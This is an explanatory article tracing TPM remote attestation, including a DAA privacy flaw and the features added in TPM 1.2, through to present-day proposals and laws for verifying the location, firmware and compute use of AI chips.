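Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, described a way to identify the computer behind a signature. During joining, the TPM sends the issuer a pseudonym computed from ζ = hash(0, issuer's basename). When signing for a verifier, the computer produces a pseudonym from ζ = hash(0, verifier's basename). If the two basenames are the same, so are the two pseudonyms. The issuer knows which computer joined, so it can identify the computer behind the supposedly anonymous signature.

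A dishonest issuer and verifier could agree to use the same basename. If two basenames matched for innocent reasons, such as one company being both issuer and verifier, an eavesdropper who had watched the computer join could make the same connection. Signatures with a random ζ were not at risk.

The fix was to replace the 0 with a 1 when signing, so the two values of ζ differ even if the basenames match. Ordinary software on the PC computes ζ, so existing chips needed no change. Smyth and colleagues checked both versions with ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols automatically. It found the attack on the original and verified privacy for the corrected version. This analysis treats the underlying cryptography as perfect, so it does not rule out every practical attack.

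### Other changes in version 1.2

A 1.1b chip cannot identify which program sent a command. This is a problem for a protected kernel like Palladium's, which might start long after the PC has booted and has to share the chip with ordinary software. Version 1.2 added four signals, called localities, that the PC's hardware can attach to a command to mark it as coming from a trusted process. The chip cannot check these signals, so it depends on the hardware to send them only for the right software.

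Some registers can also return to their starting value without a restart, probably again to support a protected kernel that starts late. In version 1.1b, a register that has already recorded other software cannot give a clean measurement of the new kernel, because its value depends on everything recorded before. A reset solves this, as long as malware cannot trigger one to erase its own measurement. A PC's designers can use locality to prevent that, by reserving a register for commands that carry a particular signal.

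The TPM owner's password unlocks every owner command. Under version 1.1b, an owner who wanted a technician or a program to do one job had to reveal that password. Version 1.2 added delegation, which lets the owner create a second password that works only for chosen commands and, if the owner wishes, only while chosen software is running. The Trusted Computing Group also hoped that home users would no longer need to remember an owner password.

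This convenience could weaken the owner's control. A list of open questions in revision 62 notes that software with permission to change the owner's password "can control the TPM completely". The list includes the question of whether this was wanted, but no answer. A person at the machine could still clear the TPM and take ownership again, but would lose the keys it protected.

Version 1.1b had fixed 160-bit registers for non-volatile storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The drafters thought such fixed allocations wasted space. Version 1.2 replaced them with a general area that the owner divides up, setting a password, register values or a write-once rule for each part. PC makers can also use this area to store the endorsement credential before the computer has an owner.

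Revision 62 explains the problem of password guessing without solving it. IBM's 1999 chip locked temporarily after three wrong passwords, but a TPM under this revision keeps no record of failed attempts. The specification argues that a lockout would let an attacker put the chip out of service for everyone, and that a separate timer for each key would cost too much. It relies on other software on the PC to slow down repeated guesses.

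Revocable endorsement keys came close to Arbaugh's first suggestion. In version 1.1b the endorsement key was permanent, which is awkward for someone who sells a computer or no longer wants it to be identifiable. Version 1.2 gives manufacturers the option of building chips whose owners can delete the key and generate another. Deleting it also removes the chip's owner and all keys that cannot move to another TPM. Safford's objection still applies in part, because nobody will trust the new key until a trusted organisation certifies it, and that organisation may want to examine the computer first.

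TPM 1.2's smaller additions included encrypted sessions between software and the chip, and at least four counters that can only go up. The counters can help software detect when someone has restored an old copy of its data. A 1.1 chip would certify only keys that could never leave it. Version 1.2 added keys that can move to another TPM with a named authority's approval, and the chip can certify those too.

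### How many people used it?

In April 2003 IBM was still almost the only company selling PCs with a 1.1 chip. Those PCs could not take part in the attestation that Anderson feared. Safford wrote in October 2002 that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys, because no customer had asked for it. Without these records IBM could not vouch for its chips, so a Privacy CA could not confirm that a request came from a genuine IBM chip. Owners could still use the chip to protect their own keys and seal their own data.

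Version 1.2 was adopted much more widely. In an article submitted in 2014, Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 million computers contained a TPM 1.2 chip. The specification became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* page lists three revisions after revision 62.

Most of those chips were probably idle. The same article cites a claim that owners had turned on only 5% of them, or about 25 million, and suggests that far fewer were in active use. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledged that requiring users to opt in had held the technology back. Even an active chip may only protect a disk key, which involves no report to anyone else, so even fewer computers must have used remote attestation.

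These figures are rough, but they are evidence against Anderson's forecast for 2008, because people would have had to turn their chips on if services had commonly required attestation. The TCG has since replaced the 1.x specifications with TPM 2.0, a redesign that lets the chip use hash functions other than SHA-1.

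## Which of these ideas do AI chip proposals use, and where does the comparison fail?

Few PC owners seem to have used remote attestation. Twenty years after version 1.2, the idea was taken up by researchers who want governments to be able to check how companies use AI chips, the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. Two early reports made the case in January 2024. Onni Aarne and colleagues wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for the research organisation RAND. Aarne and Kulp each co-wrote more detailed papers in 2025.

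### What the chips would have to prove

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chips as a promising place to check what developers are doing. It cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them need not affect ordinary computers.

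The most immediate use is export control. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by routing chips through other countries. If a chip could provide proof of its approximate location, an honest owner could easily show that nobody had diverted it.

Regulators may also want to know about very large training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A regulator who receives such a report has little evidence of its accuracy beyond the developer's own statement.

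The most ambitious use is to verify agreements between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states will not limit their AI development unless they can confirm that others are doing the same. Inspections could expose military and commercial secrets, and it would be very hard to find an inspector whom all the major powers trusted. The paper, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes that the chips themselves should verify compliance. It calls the design flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee.

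### Keys, reports and sealed weights

Three TPM mechanisms have close counterparts in these proposals.

| TPM 1.x | AI chip | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key | A private key in each chip | The inspector is supposed to learn which chip it is |
| Signed report of the registers | Signed report of the firmware or, in the proposals, of the workload | A workload report covers what the chip did after it started |
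| Data sealed to register values | Model weights or a licence that only an approved chip can use | Without a licence, the chip itself stops working |

TPM 1.2 supported Privacy CAs and direct anonymous attestation to hide which computer had produced a report. AI chip proposals have little use for either, because an inspector looking for smuggled chips needs to know which computer produced the report. They instead need to hide the developer's data, methods and model from the inspector. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chips combine detailed records into a broad statement, such as that a training run used fewer than X operations, without revealing the exact number.

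The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Under flexHEG, a chip would encrypt the weights before sending them out, and only chosen chips could decrypt them. A developer could then let a foreign data centre run the model while preventing the data centre from copying it or removing its safeguards. The developer is like the film company that encrypts a film for an approved player, and the data centre is like the PC owner.

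O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that perform operations only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence from a regulator or manufacturer. This goes further than a TPM, which can withhold a key but cannot stop the computer from running.

Attestation on AI chips can be traced to the TPM only indirectly, through trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected parts of a processor that can attest to what they run. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), says that TEEs depend on a "hardware root of trust", nearly the same phrase the TCPA's drafters used. Intel, in the documentation for its attestation service, describes a GPU with a TEE as an extension of the TEEs in ordinary processors. Sealed storage and flexHEG's encrypted weights are similar only in concept, as are a TPM and a chip that needs a licence.

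### How an inspector could check a chip's firmware

Suppose a data centre claims that one of its GPUs runs approved firmware with hash v. An inspector could check the claim as follows.

| Step | What happens | Compared with TPM 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manufacture | The manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the public key | Inherited from the endorsement key |
| 2. Start-up | The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run it if the check fails | New: a TPM blocks nothing |
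| 3. Measurement | The chip computes and records the firmware's hash, v | Inherited |
| 4. Challenge | The inspector sends a nonce | Inherited |
| 5. Report | The chip signs v together with the nonce | Inherited, but without a Privacy CA to hide the chip's identity |
| 6. Comparison | The inspector checks the certificate, signature and nonce, and looks for v on the manufacturer's list | Inherited, but one company now maintains the list |

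Step 2 is called secure boot. Anderson's mistaken first description of the TPM fits a GPU with secure boot quite well. Some chips also reject firmware with a version number below a stored minimum, so nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

NVIDIA, which designs most of the AI chips used in data centres, already offers much of this. Its verification service compares a GPU's report with Reference Integrity Manifests, NVIDIA's counterpart to the TCPA's validation data. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is identical for Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell chips. A list of one company's firmware is much easier to maintain than a list of every BIOS and boot loader in the world.

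The burden returns if the inspector also wants to check the server around the GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of its documentation for running models in protected environments, specifies the GPU's firmware and mode, the host's operating system and kernel, the software that runs virtual machines, and the guest system inside them. Several parties are responsible for keeping these correct.

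After step 6, the inspector knows that a genuine GPU started with approved firmware. The report does not show where the GPU is, who is renting it or what it has computed.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A TPM does not monitor the computer's main work. The counters in version 1.2 increase only when software increments them, so they cannot measure computation. O'Gara and colleagues list secure meters among the components an AI chip would need, along with clocks and protected memory.

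A meter on one chip would provide little information about a large training run. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip, can realistically sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. The meter on each of those 100,000 chips would then read 10^21, the same as after a month of small, unrelated jobs.

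To tell these cases apart, the inspector has to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that each can identify the others, which would also allow a limit on how many can be connected. In flexHEG, chips would exchange signed messages and add up their records. None of this covers chips without meters, so an inspector would also need a reliable inventory of the developer's hardware.

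Old chips make that inventory harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the new hardware into all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Their April 2025 paper set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, but by these estimates integrated hardware could not have displaced ordinary chips before about the end of 2028, even if work had begun when the paper came out. Adding parts to existing chips or updating their firmware would be quicker but less secure.

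### Checking location by the speed of light

A TPM has no information about where it is. An early paper by a think tank, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, compared ways to add this to AI chips and favoured measuring the delay of a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds gives a maximum distance:

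distance ≤ 150 × t km

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. As long as only the chip can sign its replies, its owner can make it seem further away by delaying them, but cannot make it seem nearer.

In practice, signals travel more slowly and take detours, which limits the accuracy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Accuracy in this range is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

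Verifying the location of chips would require little equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world, and says a firmware update should be enough on the chips. CSET compared the options and recommended signal checks supplemented by a few physical inspections.

### A processor that can enforce rules

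The guarantee processor is flexHEG's largest departure from the TPM. It would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in or out. This access is meant to let it check claims directly, whereas a TPM relies on the code that reports measurements to it.

With the right firmware, the processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a training run above some number of operations unless the developer had included certain safety features, or block a chip without proof that it was near an approved server. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. The possibilities range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

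Both processors and the memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, including the one that signs reports. The designers could also make this circuit permanently disable the AI chip. Otherwise, the owner could give up the keys and keep using the chip without any rules.

### When the owner is the attacker

Safford conceded that the TCPA's chip had little defence against its owner. This was a reasonable design choice because the chip was meant to protect the owner's data from outside software, and few laptop thieves have access to a hardware laboratory.

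An AI chip scheme has to resist attacks by the chips' owner. The owner keeps the chips in its own data centre for years and can practise on spares, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that attackers may include states. Physical attacks have already succeeded against similar security hardware, including TPMs and trusted execution environments.

How much protection a scheme needs depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for checking past use, because a state that secretly altered many chips would risk discovery. Such evidence would come too late to enforce a promise about future use. A state that no longer cared about being caught could openly break the enclosures and train any model it wanted, so the chip would have to disable itself before it could be used that way.

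Using many chips makes a limit on training harder to evade, because a cheat has to alter thousands of them, but it makes model weights harder to protect. An attacker can leak the weights by compromising any one chip that can decrypt them, just as one compromised player is enough to leak a film.

Location checks have a similar weakness, because they show only where the signing key is. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

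### Who would hold the signing keys?

The manufacturer holds other keys outside the chip, one to sign the chips' certificates and another to sign firmware. Anyone with the certificate key could certify a fake chip, and anyone with the firmware key could change what every real chip checks. A US export regulator can probably accept an American company holding both keys, but China would have little reason to accept that in a treaty.

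Petrie and colleagues answer with open-source designs, a supply chain that all parties can monitor, and firmware updates that need approval from several of them. This guards against a secret change by one party. But the paper also suggests that a chip might have to install an update every three months or so, or stop working. If the parties fell out and would not sign the next update, data centres that had followed the rules could be shut down.

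### The case for these mechanisms and the objections

Supporters argue that better checks could make export controls less sweeping. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a US government that considers restricting sales to all third countries because it worries about smuggling through them. If a chip's location could be verified, companies could keep selling to those countries. They also want research to begin early, because hardware takes years to change and nobody knows what rules future AI systems will require.

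Chip makers have objected mainly that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026).

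The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It complains that trade associations want proof at a global scale before any deployment, when only deployment could provide that proof. The complaint is fair when it comes to measuring delays. But resisting an owner who wants to cheat is harder, and a prototype run by cooperative engineers cannot show that the system would do so.

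NVIDIA has also argued against building backdoors or kill switches into chips. Location checks need neither, since they only produce a report. Licences and flexHEG's enforceable rules are much closer to what NVIDIA opposes, because an attacker who gained control of them could disable large numbers of chips at once.

The civil-liberties objection is that governments could use the same mechanisms for surveillance and to suppress legitimate work. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for limits on who may see and act on the information. But they suggest that a company like NVIDIA could use the mechanisms to enforce its terms of service, for example by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper chips sold for gaming. Anderson had warned of a similar use on PCs. Most buyers of AI chips are large companies with lawyers rather than home users, but gaming chips are a consumer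 product.

### Products and law in December 2026

Attestation is a standard feature of NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips. Location checking is newer, and NVIDIA offers it through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service introduced in 2025. A program on the customer's server sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. The service supports Hopper chips but offers attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Intel's documentation also lists attestation for the H100, a Hopper chip, so the limit is in the service.

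Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers until 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use it. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg saw this as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

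Voltgrid News pointed out that the company has not given a starting date or a list of the chips covered. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training a single frontier model. A customer in China could still use a chip in an approved data centre by renting it over the Internet.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

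The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is much less specific about technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

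Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the Act and two related bills on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the bills needed to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. If the final text keeps the committee's wording, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose a requirement on exported chips, and it could choose audits and inventories that involve no attestation.
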